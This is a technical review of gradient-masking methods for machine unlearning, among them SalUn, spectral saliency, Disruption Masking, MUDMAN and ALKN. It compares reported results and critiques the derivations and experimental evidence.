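The median threshold is a convenient default, but Fan and colleagues say it is not universal. They tried to remove airplanes from a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, varying the share of weights they updated. Updating 90% of the weights removed the airplanes but lowered image quality, while updating 10% preserved quality but left the airplanes. The classifier showed the same pattern. When too few weights were updated, the forgotten images stayed too easy to recognize, and when too many were, the model overshot the retrained reference.

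The best density also depends on how much there is to forget, and it fell as the forget set grew. Fan and colleagues argue that a larger forget set affects the model more and so calls for a tighter limit on what can change. They searched for each best density in steps of ten percentage points. A developer without a retrained model for reference has no obvious target for such a search.

SalUn's recommended density of 50% can fail badly on one-step generators, which turn random noise into a finished image in a single pass, where a diffusion model takes tens or hundreds. Choi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, adapted SalUn to two such generators as a baseline for their own method. Image quality collapsed at 50%, so they allowed only the top 5% of weights to be updated. They attribute the collapse to disruption of the single-pass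 mapping. That would fit the fact that a one-step generator, unlike a diffusion model, has no later steps in which to correct an error. They report the collapse as an observation, without a curve of quality against density.

Even at 5% the results were poor. On the first generator, SalUn reduced the number of images from the target class by 61% on average, while FID rose from 4.6 to 42.0. On the second, the reduction was 76% and FID rose from 8.0 to 32.7. Some of this damage may come from the loss rather than the mask. The adapted loss trains the generator to output pure noise wherever it used to produce the target class, and FID is computed on a random sample of the generator's outputs, including any such noise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a density tuned on one architecture may not suit another, but weaker evidence about what the right density would be.

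### Scoring directions instead of entries

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and what it has learned may lie in a combination of many entries, none of which has a remarkable gradient by itself. Scoring each entry separately can miss these combinations. Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) score the combinations instead in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*.

They use the singular value decomposition, which writes a gradient matrix G as a sum of simple pieces:

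G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition splits the gradient matrix into pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each piece links one input direction v to one output direction u, and its singular value σ gives its strength. If every entry of a two-by-two gradient is 1, scoring the entries individually gives four equal scores and no basis for choosing among them. The decomposition of the same gradient has only one nonzero piece, with strength 2.

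At every training step, Bai and colleagues' method computes the gradient of the combined forget and retain losses. It decomposes the gradient of each weight matrix into components, keeps a fixed fraction of them, starting from the strongest, and uses their sum as the update. For parameters that don't form a matrix, it applies a threshold to each gradient entry, as in SalUn. The method was inspired by Muon, a recent training algorithm that gives all components equal strength so that the model also learns from rare directions. For unlearning, Bai and colleagues propose the reverse, which is to keep only the strongest components.

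This method is not strictly a gradient mask, because a single piece can alter every entry of a matrix, so no weight is guaranteed to keep its value. It is more like a low-rank adapter, except that the kept directions can differ from step to step, so the total change may have a higher rank than any single update. The score also depends on retained data, since the retain loss contributes to the gradient.

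The argument for dropping weak pieces is that a small singular value can conceal a conflict. For a given direction v, let p be the size of the forget gradient's push, q the size of the retain gradient's push, and a the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they agree and −1 when they oppose each other. The strength of the combined piece satisfies

σ² = p² + q² + 2apq ≥ (p + q)² · (1 + a)/2.

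If σ is a tenth of p + q, then (1 + a)/2 is at most 0.01, so a is at most −0.98 and two substantial pushes have almost cancelled. Bai and colleagues show that when the conflict along a direction is strong enough, a small step along it improves one loss only by worsening the other.

The filter doesn't catch every conflict. If the forget gradient has strength 10 along a direction and the retain gradient opposes it with strength 5, the remaining component has strength 5, which may rank among the strongest and stay in the update. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold on conflict might work better. They chose singular values because measuring conflict takes more computation, since the two gradients must be calculated separately and compared along each direction.

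They extend the argument to single entries and present it as a justification for SalUn-style masks. But the extension covers entries whose combined forget-and-retain gradient is small, while SalUn ranks entries by the forget gradient alone. The forget gradient can be small simply because the weight has little to do with the forget set, without any conflict between forgetting and retaining. The proof therefore applies to a close variant of SalUn, not to the published algorithm.

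The measured gains are mostly small. When forgetting a tenth of CIFAR-10, the new method had an average gap of 1.10 percentage points over five random seeds, compared with 1.21 for SalUn. A paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.034, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Bai and colleagues report larger relative reductions in the gap: 18% when forgetting half of CIFAR-10 and 27.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset. On a diffusion model, they report complete removal of the target class and a 23.6% improvement in image quality on the retained classes. For language models, the trade-off between utility and forgetting on TOFU improved by an average of 0.0125.

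### An error bound for pruned models

Theory about masks and unlearning is scarce, and the best-known result concerns pruning. Jia and colleagues consider a pruned model from which a developer removes one training example by gradient ascent. They bound the distance between its weights and those of the retrained reference:

error = O(η² · t · ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖ · σ(m)).

Here m is the pruning mask, θ₀ the weights before training, θₜ the weights after t steps of training, and η the step size. The double bars denote Euclidean length. σ(m) is the largest curvature of the loss among the weights that remain after pruning, and is unrelated to the singular values of a gradient. O means "at most a constant times".

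The reasoning behind it is fairly simple. If the gradients did not depend on the current weights, an example's whole effect on the model would be the gradients it had contributed, and ascent could undo them exactly by adding them back. In a real network, each update moves the weights and so alters every later gradient. The alteration is roughly the curvature times the distance moved so far. If the weights move at a steady pace, they have covered a fraction i/t of the total distance after i steps. The error from step i is then about η times σ(m) times i/t times that distance, and adding up all the steps gives roughly

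η · (t/2) · ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖ · σ(m).

This has one factor of η where the published bound has two. The proof replaces a sum of gradients with the distance, but that sum should equal the distance divided by η. The discrepancy doesn't affect how the bound depends on the mask.

Pruning shrinks the bound because only the remaining weights count. If 100 weights each move by 1 during training, the total Euclidean distance is 10. If pruning leaves five of them, the distance is about 2.2. This assumes that the remaining weights move no further than they would have in a dense model, which uses all its weights. They may well have to move further, because fewer weights are available to fit the same data.

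Jia and colleagues tested the idea by removing whole classes from ResNet-18, first with the dense model and then with 95% of its weights pruned. With pruning, the average gap fell from 25.8 to 11.5 for fine-tuning and from 5.4 to 1.1 for influence unlearning. Gradient ascent, the only one of their methods that the bound describes, improved least. Its gap fell from 7.1 to 6.4, and its retain accuracy fell from 92.6% to 87.7%. They compared each pruned model with a retrained model that was also pruned, so the gap doesn't include the three points of test accuracy that the retrained model itself lost to pruning.

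### Why the bound does not cover masked updates

This result does not support gradient masks, even though both techniques use a list of mostly zeros, because the proof requires the pruning mask to be in place throughout the original training. The pruned weights are then zero in both the unlearned and the retrained model, so they add nothing to the distance between the two.

A gradient mask on a dense model arrives after training has finished. By then the forget set has influenced all the weights, including those the mask closes, and unlearning can't correct the closed ones. However well the open weights do,

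‖unlearned − retrained‖ ≥ ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (original − retrained)‖.

The right-hand side is the distance between the original model and the retrained reference, measured over the closed weights only. Closing more weights can only increase this distance, so lower density raises the lower bound, whereas more pruning lowers the bound of Jia and colleagues.

In the three-weight example, the original model is (2, 1, 1) and the retrained reference is (0, 1, 1). A mask that lets the first weight change can reduce the distance to the reference to zero, because any weights it keeps fixed already match. A mask that lets only the second weight change leaves the model at least 2 away from the reference, however long training lasts.

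Distance between weights is a crude standard, since two networks with very different weights can behave alike. The lower bound on this distance therefore doesn't prove that a masked update must behave badly, but it does mean that any reassurance has to come from evidence other than the pruning result.

### When the pruning mask depends on the forget set

The pattern of zeros in a pruned model may itself carry a trace of the training data, because the usual pruning methods select weights for removal based on their trained values. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, argue that a deletion request should cover this pattern as well. They pruned 60% of ResNet-18's weights using the full training data, then repeated the process with 5% of the data deleted. Only about 58% of the pruned positions matched.

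That figure is hard to interpret. Two masks that each prune a random 60% of the weights would, on average, share 60% of their pruned positions. If Xiao and colleagues count overlap in this way, the two patterns are no more alike than chance would make them, which seems a large change for a 5% deletion to cause. Random variation between training runs might explain much of it. Before attributing the difference to the deleted images, one would want to compare it with the difference between two runs on identical data with different random seeds.

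Jia and colleagues chose their pruning methods with the mask's dependence on the training data in mind, and their results are easier to interpret. SynFlow prunes before training and uses no data. One-shot magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights of the trained model in a single step. Both made unlearning by fine-tuning more effective. Iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between training and pruning and so depends heavily on the training data, brought no benefit, and forgetting got worse as they pruned more weights. But they kept the mask fixed during unlearning, so any trace of the forgotten data already in it would remain.

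Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy called un-pruning. It gives the pruned weights new starting values, runs any existing unlearning method on the whole network, and reopens some of the pruned positions, choosing those with the largest weights. After several rounds, it prunes the network back to its original size. At 60% pruning, retraining from scratch and repruning took about 12,200 seconds, while un-pruning took between 48 and about 1,780 seconds, depending on the unlearning method.

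The success of un-pruning varied with the unlearning method used. Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each network's weights and those of a network retrained and pruned without the deleted data. The divergence was 19.7 for the original pruned network and 16.9 after un-pruning with Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights. With each of the other five unlearning methods, it stayed between 19.3 and 19.7.

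## How are weights selected so that other knowledge is spared?

Training a model to forget one fact usually weakens related facts too. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a post by the developers of MUDMAN, an unlearning method for language models, measured this by training a model to stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model also became less likely to complete the matching sentence about Italy with "Rome", a side effect about 75% as strong as the intended one. The side effect was generally stronger for countries nearer France and very weak in languages with other alphabets. The developers guess that unlearning mostly damaged the model's handling of the English word "capital" in sentences of this kind.

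A saliency score computed on the forget set can't prevent this, because the weights that process "capital" have large gradients on the sentence about France. Most of the rules below therefore use other data, such as sentences about other countries, both to choose the weights and to compute the loss.

### Comparing importance weight by weight

Selective Synaptic Dampening, which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup introduced in 2023, compares how much each weight matters to the forget set with how much it matters to the training data as a whole. It measures importance by squaring a weight's gradient on each example and averaging the squares. Gradients of +5 and −5 therefore don't cancel, as they do in SalUn's score. Let F be a weight's importance on the forget set and D its importance on all the training data. The method selects the weight if

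F > α · D

and then multiplies it by

β = min(λ · D/F, 1),

where α and λ are settings. Suppose α is 10 and λ is 1. A weight with F = 50 and D = 2 is 25 times as important to the forget set as to the data overall, so the method shrinks it to 4% of its value. A weight with F = 10 and D = 2 has a ratio of only 5 and keeps its value.

The method shrinks the selected weights once, without further training, so it needs neither a gradient mask nor an unlearning loss. This is less drastic than deleting the weights, but it relies on the assumption that a smaller weight holds less of the target knowledge.

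The ratio solves the problem that forget-only scores had in the three-weight example, where the forget input was (1, 1, 0) and the retain input was (0, 1, 1). Using squared inputs in place of squared gradients, forget-set importance is (1, 1, 0) and average importance over both inputs is (0.5, 1, 0.5). The first weight has a ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 1, so an α of 1.5 selects only the first. Dampening with λ = 1 halves that weight from 2 to 1, which lowers the forget output from 3 to 2 and leaves the retain output at 2. A smaller λ would lower the forget output further.

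WAGLE, a 2024 method from a team that again included Jia, sets up the choice as an optimization problem with two levels. The inner level adjusts the weights to minimize the retain loss. The outer level asks how much the forget loss would change if one of those adjusted weights were removed. Approximating both levels with gradients gives each weight the score

S = g_f · (θ − g_r/γ),

where θ is the weight's value, g_f and g_r are its gradients on the forget and retain losses, and γ stands for the curvature of the retain loss. The term in brackets is roughly where the weight would settle if training continued on the retain set alone. Multiplying it by g_f estimates how much the forget loss depends on having the weight there rather than at zero. WAGLE computes the scores before unlearning starts and opens the top-scoring weights.

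The retain set can have very little influence on this score. In a well-trained model g_r is close to zero for most weights, so unless γ is also small, S is nearly g_f · θ, which depends only on the forget set.

WAGLE did poorly as a baseline in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to make Phi-1.5 forget four of TOFU's fictitious authors. WAGLE lowered ROUGE-L on those authors from 0.96 to 0.77, far above the roughly 0.35 they count as sufficient forgetting, while utility fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Their own method reached 0.37 and kept utility at 0.51. Tests by the developers of a rival method deserve some caution, especially here, because WAGLE removed so little and a different learning rate might have changed that.

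### Comparing modules, tensors and neurons

MemFlex, also from 2024, compares the forget and retain gradients one module at a time. It updates a module if the forget gradient is large and points in a clearly different direction from the retain gradient. It measures the difference in direction by the cosine between the two gradients, which is near zero when they are unrelated. If a module's forget gradient is (3, 4) and its retain gradient is (4, −3), the cosine is 0, and a small step along the forget gradient has no first-order effect on the retain loss. If the retain gradient is instead (6, 8), the cosine is 1 and MemFlex leaves the module unchanged.

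A single cosine for a whole module can be close to zero even when some weights conflict sharply with the retain set, because weights that align with the retain set can offset those that conflict.

In *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, Shi and Wang (2026) also select large units, but they compare only gradient sizes. Their unit is the tensor, a block of weights that the program stores together, such as one convolution kernel or one attention matrix. Each tensor's score is the Euclidean length of its gradient divided by its number of entries. They first exclude the tensors with the highest scores on the retain set, then allow updates to those that score highest on the forget set. In their main test, both cut-offs were 10%.

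Dividing by the number of entries overcorrects for tensor size. If every entry of a tensor with n entries has a gradient of size g, the length is g√n and the score is g/√n. A tensor with 100 entries therefore scores ten times as high as one with 10,000 entries and identical gradients. Because the filter is biased towards small tensors, opening 10% of the tensors may open far less than 10% of the weights.

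The mask also has an unusual role in this method. Shi and Wang start with the original model and a second model that some existing method has already unlearned. They join the two with a curve,

weights(t) = (1 − t)² · original + 2t(1 − t) · control + t² · unlearned,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only the control model, which bends the curve towards weights that do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set. The developer can then pick any point on the curve, depending on how much forgetting is needed. The mask restricts updates to the control model. A weight that it closes can still change between the original and the final model, because a quarter of the value at t = 0.5 comes from the unlearned model, which had no such mask.

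On CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the images to be forgotten, the mask sped up training by 75% because the program could skip the gradients of closed tensors. A random mask of 10% gave retain accuracy 3.4 percentage points lower at the middle of the curve, while forget accuracy differed by only 1.3 points, which is some evidence for the selection rule. But the scoring formula makes it likely that the random mask opened larger tensors, so part of the difference could come from its opening more weights.

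In *SIMU*, Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025) choose individual neurons in a language model's MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately and seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. To score a neuron, they scale its activation from zero up to its normal value in m equal steps. At each step they compute the gradient of the loss on a forget-set answer with respect to that activation. The score is

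(1/m) · Σ (normal activation × gradient),

summed over all the steps and all the forget-set examples. For small steps, this sum approximates the difference between the loss with the neuron fully active and the loss with it switched off. As printed, the formula gives a negative score to a neuron that helps produce the answer, because activating it lowers the loss. The program presumably reverses the sign. A neuron counts as critical if its score exceeds a chosen fraction of the highest score in its layer.

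This score uses no retained data, so SIMU belongs with the forget-only rules in that respect and relies on the retain loss of gradient difference to protect other knowledge. It trains all the attention layers and the selected neurons, and freezes the remaining weights. Agarwal and colleagues take unusual care to keep the unselected neurons fixed. They use the Sophia optimizer, which divides a running average of gradients by an estimate of curvature and applies weight decay. They mask the running average, the curvature estimate and the final step, so none of the three can change an unselected neuron.

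The table compares SIMU with gradient difference, which was run with the same optimizer but no mask. TOFU figures are the percentage of answers that match exactly.

| Model | Method | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | No mask | 10.3% | 72.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | SIMU | 20.0% | 78.0% |
| OLMo 1B | Original | 77.5% | 78.8% |
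| OLMo 1B | No mask | 22.8% | 78.0% |
| OLMo 1B | SIMU | 10.3% | 75.5% |

The mask preserved more and removed less on Llama, whereas on OLMo it removed more and preserved slightly less. Either result could come from moving along the same trade-off between forgetting and retention.

The evidence for SIMU is stronger on LUME, a benchmark of invented stories, fake personal details and real documents. Llama could still reproduce 1.9% of the forget-set text after unlearning without the mask, but only 0.3% with it, and its score for reproducing retain-set text rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The comparison still can't isolate the effect of the choice of neurons, because SIMU also froze whole parts of the network that the unmasked method could change.

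### Moving only where the signs agree

All these rules measure how much a weight matters to the retained data. It may be more useful to consider which way the weight should move, because a change that removes part of the target knowledge could worsen performance on the retained data, leave it unchanged or even improve it, depending on the direction.

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, the paper behind the post about capitals, base their mask on this idea. They call it Disruption Masking. For each weight, let g_u be the gradient of the unlearning loss, which training lowers in order to forget, and g_r the gradient of the retain loss. The update uses

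g_u where sign(g_u) = sign(g_r), and 0 elsewhere.

If both gradients are positive, decreasing the weight lowers both losses, and if both are negative, increasing it does. If the signs differ, any change that lowers one loss raises the other, so the mask leaves the weight unchanged.

Suppose g_u = (0.4, 0.2, −0.1) and g_r = (0.1, −0.5, −0.2). For steps so small that the gradients hardly change, an update of step size η changes the retain loss by about −η times the sum of the products of its entries with those of g_r. For the unmasked update, the products are 0.04, −0.10 and 0.02, which add up to −0.04, so the retain loss rises by 0.04η. Only the second weight contributes to this rise. Its entries in g_u and g_r have opposite signs, so the mask sets its update to zero. The remaining products add up to 0.06, and the retain loss falls by 0.06η.

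The cosine between these two gradients is only −0.16, so they are almost unrelated overall. A rule that compared them across all three weights as one module would not detect the conflict at the second weight.

The MUDMAN paper also tests A-GEM, a technique for teaching a network new tasks without losing old ones. A-GEM subtracts just enough of the retain gradient from the update that, to first order, the update leaves the retain loss unchanged. The table shows all three updates for the same example.

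| Update | Direction | Change in retain loss | Change in unlearning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | (0.4, 0.2, −0.1) | +0.04η | −0.21η |
| A-GEM | (0.41, 0.13, −0.13) | 0 | −0.20η |
| Disruption Masking | (0.4, 0, −0.1) | −0.06η | −0.17η |

The sign mask gives up about a fifth of the progress on forgetting, much more than A-GEM does. The developers found this worthwhile in their experiments, where A-GEM helped but did not protect other knowledge enough.

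The mask is not very sparse. Sondej and colleagues found that the two signs agree for about half of the weights, roughly the rate expected by chance. They also tried ranking weights by a combined measure of high value for forgetting and low damage to the retained data, then opening only the top group. When they tuned the size of that group, around half of the weights again worked best. They dropped the ranking because the signs gave a similar density without tuning.

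### Where the guarantee ends

The promise of a falling retain loss depends on small steps. Suppose the retain loss in the example curves upward equally in every direction, with curvature c. The masked step then changes it by

−0.06η + 0.085cη².

With c = 10, the retain loss rises once η exceeds about 0.07. If the retain gradient were a tenth as large, the limit would be about 0.007. A finished model usually has small gradients because it has settled near a minimum of its training loss. The sign mask's guarantee is therefore weakest for finished models, which are the ones people want to use it on, although repeating the comparison at every step helps.

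The guarantee also covers only the retain data that the developer sampled, so a retain set with nothing about geography would not protect knowledge about Rome. The guarantee can fail even for the sampled data, because each training step computes the gradient on a small batch, and that gradient's sign can differ from the sign for the whole set. Sondej and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing g_u with a running average of past retain gradients.

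They also tested a more cautious average of absolute values, so that a weight counted as risky if changing it would hurt in some contexts and help in others, but this worked less well. Averaging the unlearning gradients in the same way brought no benefit, which suggests that a developer needs to know precisely which weights matter for the retained data but needs less precision for the forget set.

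Dine, Furon and Faure (2025), in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, treat batch noise explicitly. They call an update feasible if, to first order, it increases neither the unlearning loss nor the retain loss, and they arrive at the same sign mask as a way to construct one. They then model each measured gradient as the true gradient plus Gaussian noise. If a weight's measured gradient is ĝ and its noise has standard deviation s, the probability that the true gradient is positive is φ = Φ(ĝ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two true signs agree with probability

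f = φ_u · φ_r + (1 − φ_u)(1 − φ_r).

In the three-weight example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on every entry gives f ≈ 0.68, 0.16 and 0.63. The sign mask treats the first and third weights as certain, although the evidence for them is fairly weak. When Dine and colleagues applied unlearning to an image classifier, they found that the signs probably agreed for about a quarter of the weights and probably disagreed for another quarter. For the other half, the batch gave little evidence either way.

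They use f in two ways. One version updates a weight only if f exceeds a threshold. The other, the focus vector, has no such cutoff and multiplies each weight's update by f. When noise is negligible, f is 0 or 1 and the focus vector becomes the sign mask. As noise becomes overwhelming, f approaches one half everywhere, so the vector only halves the step size.

For the focus vector, Dine and colleagues prove that a small enough step lowers both losses in expectation, or at least does not raise them. The proof assumes that the two measured gradients have an expected inner product of zero. Under that assumption the mask hardly matters, because the unmasked update −(a·g_u + b·g_r), with a and b positive, has the same guarantee. Its expected inner product with the true unlearning gradient is −a times that gradient's squared length, because the cross term vanishes, and the same holds for the retain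 gradient with b. To check the assumption, they measured inner products and found values around 0.00001 or smaller, but small gradients would produce small inner products even if they pointed in conflicting directions.

The evidence for the method comes from experiments, all on image classifiers. The table shows results for forgetting a random tenth of the training data, first with random labelling on CIFAR-10, then with gradient difference on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The gap is forget accuracy minus the retrained reference's forget accuracy, in percentage points, so zero is ideal.

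| Mask | Test accuracy, random labelling | Gap, random labelling | Test accuracy, gradient difference | Gap, gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | +4.6 | 94.8% | +3.1 |
| SalUn | 92.8% | +4.7 | 94.5% | +2.7 |
| Signs agree | 92.2% | +2.3 | 76.0% | −46.1 |
| Threshold on f | 91.7% | +0.5 | 93.2% | +0.4 |
| Focus vector | 91.7% | +0.4 | 93.4% | +0.1 |

The plain sign mask wrecked the model when used with gradient difference. Dine and colleagues attribute this to noisy signs, which let harmful updates through. But their noise-aware mask is looser than the plain one, because its default threshold on f is 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5 would reproduce the plain mask exactly. It therefore admits weights whose signs probably disagree.

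Another explanation that fits these settings at least as well is that the mask blocks repair along with damage where the signs disagree. Dine and colleagues apply the mask to the whole update, in which the retain gradient has 95% of the weighting. The looser versions let some of the repair through. Sondej and colleagues' version of the sign mask avoids this problem because they mask only the unlearning gradient and apply the retain gradient to every weight they train.

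Although the focus vector gave better forget accuracy, with random labelling it lowered test accuracy by about one point. It also made the model agree less often with the retrained reference on individual forget-set images, 90.6% of the time compared with 93.2% without a mask. The share of forget-set images that a membership attack still recognized as training data fell from 0.89 to 0.77. Dine and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the share for the retrained reference was 0.84, which is closer to 0.89 than to 0.77.

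### MUDMAN and what remains after relearning

Disruption Masking protects other knowledge during unlearning. Sondej and colleagues care about this mainly because they want the forgetting to last. If unlearning suppresses a hazardous fact by breaking some general ability, such as the use of the word "capital", training on harmless text that needs the same ability could bring the fact back.

MUDMAN combines the mask with two other techniques in one repeated loop:

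1. Every few rounds, copy the current model. The copy is called the adversary.
2. Compute the retain gradient on the main model, add it to the running average and use that average to update the main model.
3. Train the adversary for one step on the forget set, as an attacker trying to restore the knowledge would.
4. Compute the unlearning gradient on the adversary and divide it by its overall length.
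5. Set to zero every entry whose sign differs from the running average, and apply the rest to the main model.

The method uses an adversary because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, can't detect dormant knowledge. Sondej and colleagues think that ordinary unlearning soon switches off the parts of the network that produce the target, so their gradients vanish while their weights stay largely intact. Training the adversarial copy on the forget set switches those parts back on, which lets unlearning continue. This explanation is a hypothesis, and they say nobody had previously offered a mechanism. Step 4 counters the shrinking of gradients late in unlearning.

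Computing the unlearning gradient on a copy of the model (the adversary) weakens the guarantee of forgetting, because a step that increases forgetting in the copy may not do so in the main model. The sign check still protects the main model's retain loss to first order.

MUDMAN also restricts updates to the first layer of each MLP, or to the gating matrix in models that have one. Sondej and colleagues found that changing the second MLP layer, or the query and key matrices of attention, greatly hurt general performance and improved forgetting only a little.

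The experiments used three small language models with 14 million, 135 million and about 1 billion weights. The tasks were to forget how to write Python while retaining encyclopaedia text, and to forget molecular biology while retaining general text. Each method was tuned over hundreds of trials. Every trial ended with a fixed period of relearning on the forget set, and the search favoured settings whose forgetting survived that relearning. It rejected any trial in which the retain loss had risen more than 0.05 above its starting value. The methods were therefore compared at roughly equal retention, unlike in the experiments on SalUn.

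The main competitor was TAR, an earlier method that also trains against an adversary. Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%, but they don't tie that figure to a particular score. MUDMAN did better for every model and task. When they removed its parts one at a time, removing the sign mask hurt performance most, and the mask accounted for most of the lead over TAR. Removing the adversary or the normalization sometimes made no significant difference. In a separate test on the smallest model, forget-set loss after relearning was 8.5 with normalization and 4.8 without it. The comparison with TAR left out that method's usual first stage, which adds noise to the model's internal representations, so the result applies only to TAR's core.

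They also measured the largest model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, which started at about 45%. After the same relearning but no unlearning, accuracy was 43.5%. MUDMAN lowered it further, and by more than the adapted TAR did. In the discussion under the progress report, however, a reader called the drop surprisingly weak, and the developer replied that it was "underwhelming". The developer blamed a mask that was still not selective enough and a forget set of general molecular biology that overlaps little with WMDP.

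Sondej and colleagues checked retained ability in this test using MMLU accuracy, which they allowed to fall by at most one percentage point. They removed all biology and health questions from MMLU, so the check could not detect damage to harmless biology knowledge, which is where the result for Paris and Rome suggests the damage would be.

### Masks that change during training

A mask chosen before unlearning is based on the original model and can become outdated as the weights change. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two language models, of 7 and 8 billion weights, during ordinary fine-tuning on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment analysis. They repeatedly identified each task's circuit, the smallest set of connected components that reproduces the model's behaviour on that task. The circuits changed substantially, even for a task the model already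 performed with more than 85% accuracy. Attention components changed much more than MLP components.

These models were learning tasks, not unlearning them, but Sondej and colleagues saw a similar pattern in unlearning. To save computation, they calculated the gradient that locates the target once, on the original model, and reused it throughout. This worked about as well as the full method at first but later did worse. The finding about MLP layers may explain why a fixed mask does less harm when the target is factual knowledge, which is mostly stored in those layers.

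Repeated deletion requests make a fixed mask harder to justify. Wuerkaixi and colleagues studied a model that must forget one group of fictitious authors after another. They found that each request also partly erases authors whose deletion has not yet been requested, because the profiles resemble one another, as with the spillover between Paris and Rome. If the developer then unlearns those authors at full strength, the model forgets too much and loses more utility than it would have from the same request on its own.

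Their method, Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation (ALKN), uses the subtraction approach that Lee and colleagues tested: train on the forget set, then subtract the change, here multiplied by λ. It sets weaker training targets for examples the model has already half forgotten. A gradient mask controls which weights can change during this training. Each weight has a score m, which starts at zero for every request and changes at each step by

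m ← m + λ · G_u · G_r − μ · M.

G_u is the gradient on the forget set and G_r the gradient on the retain set. M is 1 if an earlier request used the weight, so the last term favours unused weights for new requests. If the mask selects a used weight anyway, that weight gets a lower learning rate. During each request, mask density falls from 100% to 30% as the method stops updating the weights with the lowest scores. Low-scoring weights therefore still receive a few small updates before this happens. The retain gradient stays fixed at its value from the start of the request.

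Wuerkaixi and colleagues say their rule favours weights where the two gradients have the same sign. This resembles Disruption Masking, but here G_u comes from a loss that strengthens the target knowledge, and the resulting weight change is then subtracted. If G_u is 0.4 and G_r is 0.1, training lowers the weight, subtracting the change raises it, and the retain loss goes up, yet the formula gives that weight a higher score. Their derivation drops a minus sign between two steps, and restoring it would reverse the preference. The code they ran may have the correct sign.

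The table gives results for Phi-1.5 after five requests, each covering four TOFU authors. ROUGE-L refers to the last four.

| Method | ROUGE-L on forgotten authors | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| WAGLE | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| ALKN without the mask | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| ALKN | 0.33 | 0.45 |

ALKN kept 87% of the original utility, far more than the alternatives but less than the "over 95%" that Wuerkaixi and colleagues claim in their introduction. Removing the mask lowered the final score by 0.06, but the model also forgot slightly more. For the last request, ALKN passed TOFU's forget quality test without the mask (p = 0.79) but failed with it (p = 0.01).

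Sparing other knowledge was harder with longer texts. After Llama 2 unlearned three Harry Potter books in turn, ALKN's score on related material it was supposed to keep fell from 0.69 to 0.46. WAGLE's score fell to 0.37 even though it caused less forgetting, and the score for NPO with a retain loss fell to zero.

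## Do selected weights work better than randomly chosen ones?

A random mask that lets half of a network's weights change still freezes the other half. If it works as well as a saliency mask of the same density, the benefit comes from the loss or from changing fewer weights, and the saliency scores were unnecessary. Most of the researchers cited below found little or no advantage for the selected weights. One team found a clear advantage, but it used a different kind of selection and a different measure of success.

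### Forgetting one class with different masks

Habbati and colleagues compared SalUn's mask with a random mask of equal density, a Fisher mask, and no mask at all. SalUn's mask allows updates only to the half of the weights with the largest forget-set gradients, while the Fisher mask selects the half with the largest average squared gradient on the forget set. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, then removed one class at a time, testing ten classes from each dataset with three random seeds per class. Every run used the same loss, learning rate and ten passes over the data, so only the mask differed. They held the frozen weights at their original values at every step, so neither momentum nor weight decay could change them.

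Forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% with SalUn's mask, with the random mask and without a mask. Any difference between the masks had to lie inside the network, so Habbati and colleagues examined the 512 activations that ResNet-18 computes just before its final layer.

In one test, they kept the network fixed and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier (here logistic regression), on its activations for labelled images from every class, including the forgotten one. The score is the share of new images from the forgotten class that the probe identifies correctly.

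The other main test, prototype recovery, needs only five images of the forgotten class. It averages their activations into a prototype and counts how many other images of that class are closer to this prototype than to the prototypes of the remaining classes.

To claim that two masks work equally well, it isn't enough to find no significant difference, since a small or noisy experiment would often find none. Habbati and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test made of two one-sided tests, with a margin of 5 percentage points fixed in advance. One test has to rule out that the first mask scores at least 5 points lower than the second, and the other that it scores at least 5 points higher. With ten classes, both of these must hold:

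(d + 5)/s > 1.83 and (5 − d)/s > 1.83,

where d is the average difference in points and s its standard error. The average difference in prototype recovery between SalUn's mask and the random one on CIFAR-10 was −0.6, so the masks count as equivalent if s is below about 2.4.

| Model | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-10 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.3% | 67.9% |
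| SalUn's mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| Early layers only | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| Retrained reference | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, SalUn's mask, the random mask, the Fisher mask and the unmasked update all passed the equivalence test against one another. All four left the forgotten class about 52 points more recoverable than it was in the retrained reference. Some of that gap may be due to training length, since the reference trained for only 40 passes, compared with 182 for the original model, and could have developed weaker features as a result. SalUn's mask also had no consistent advantage in tests on three classes with densities between 10% and 70%.

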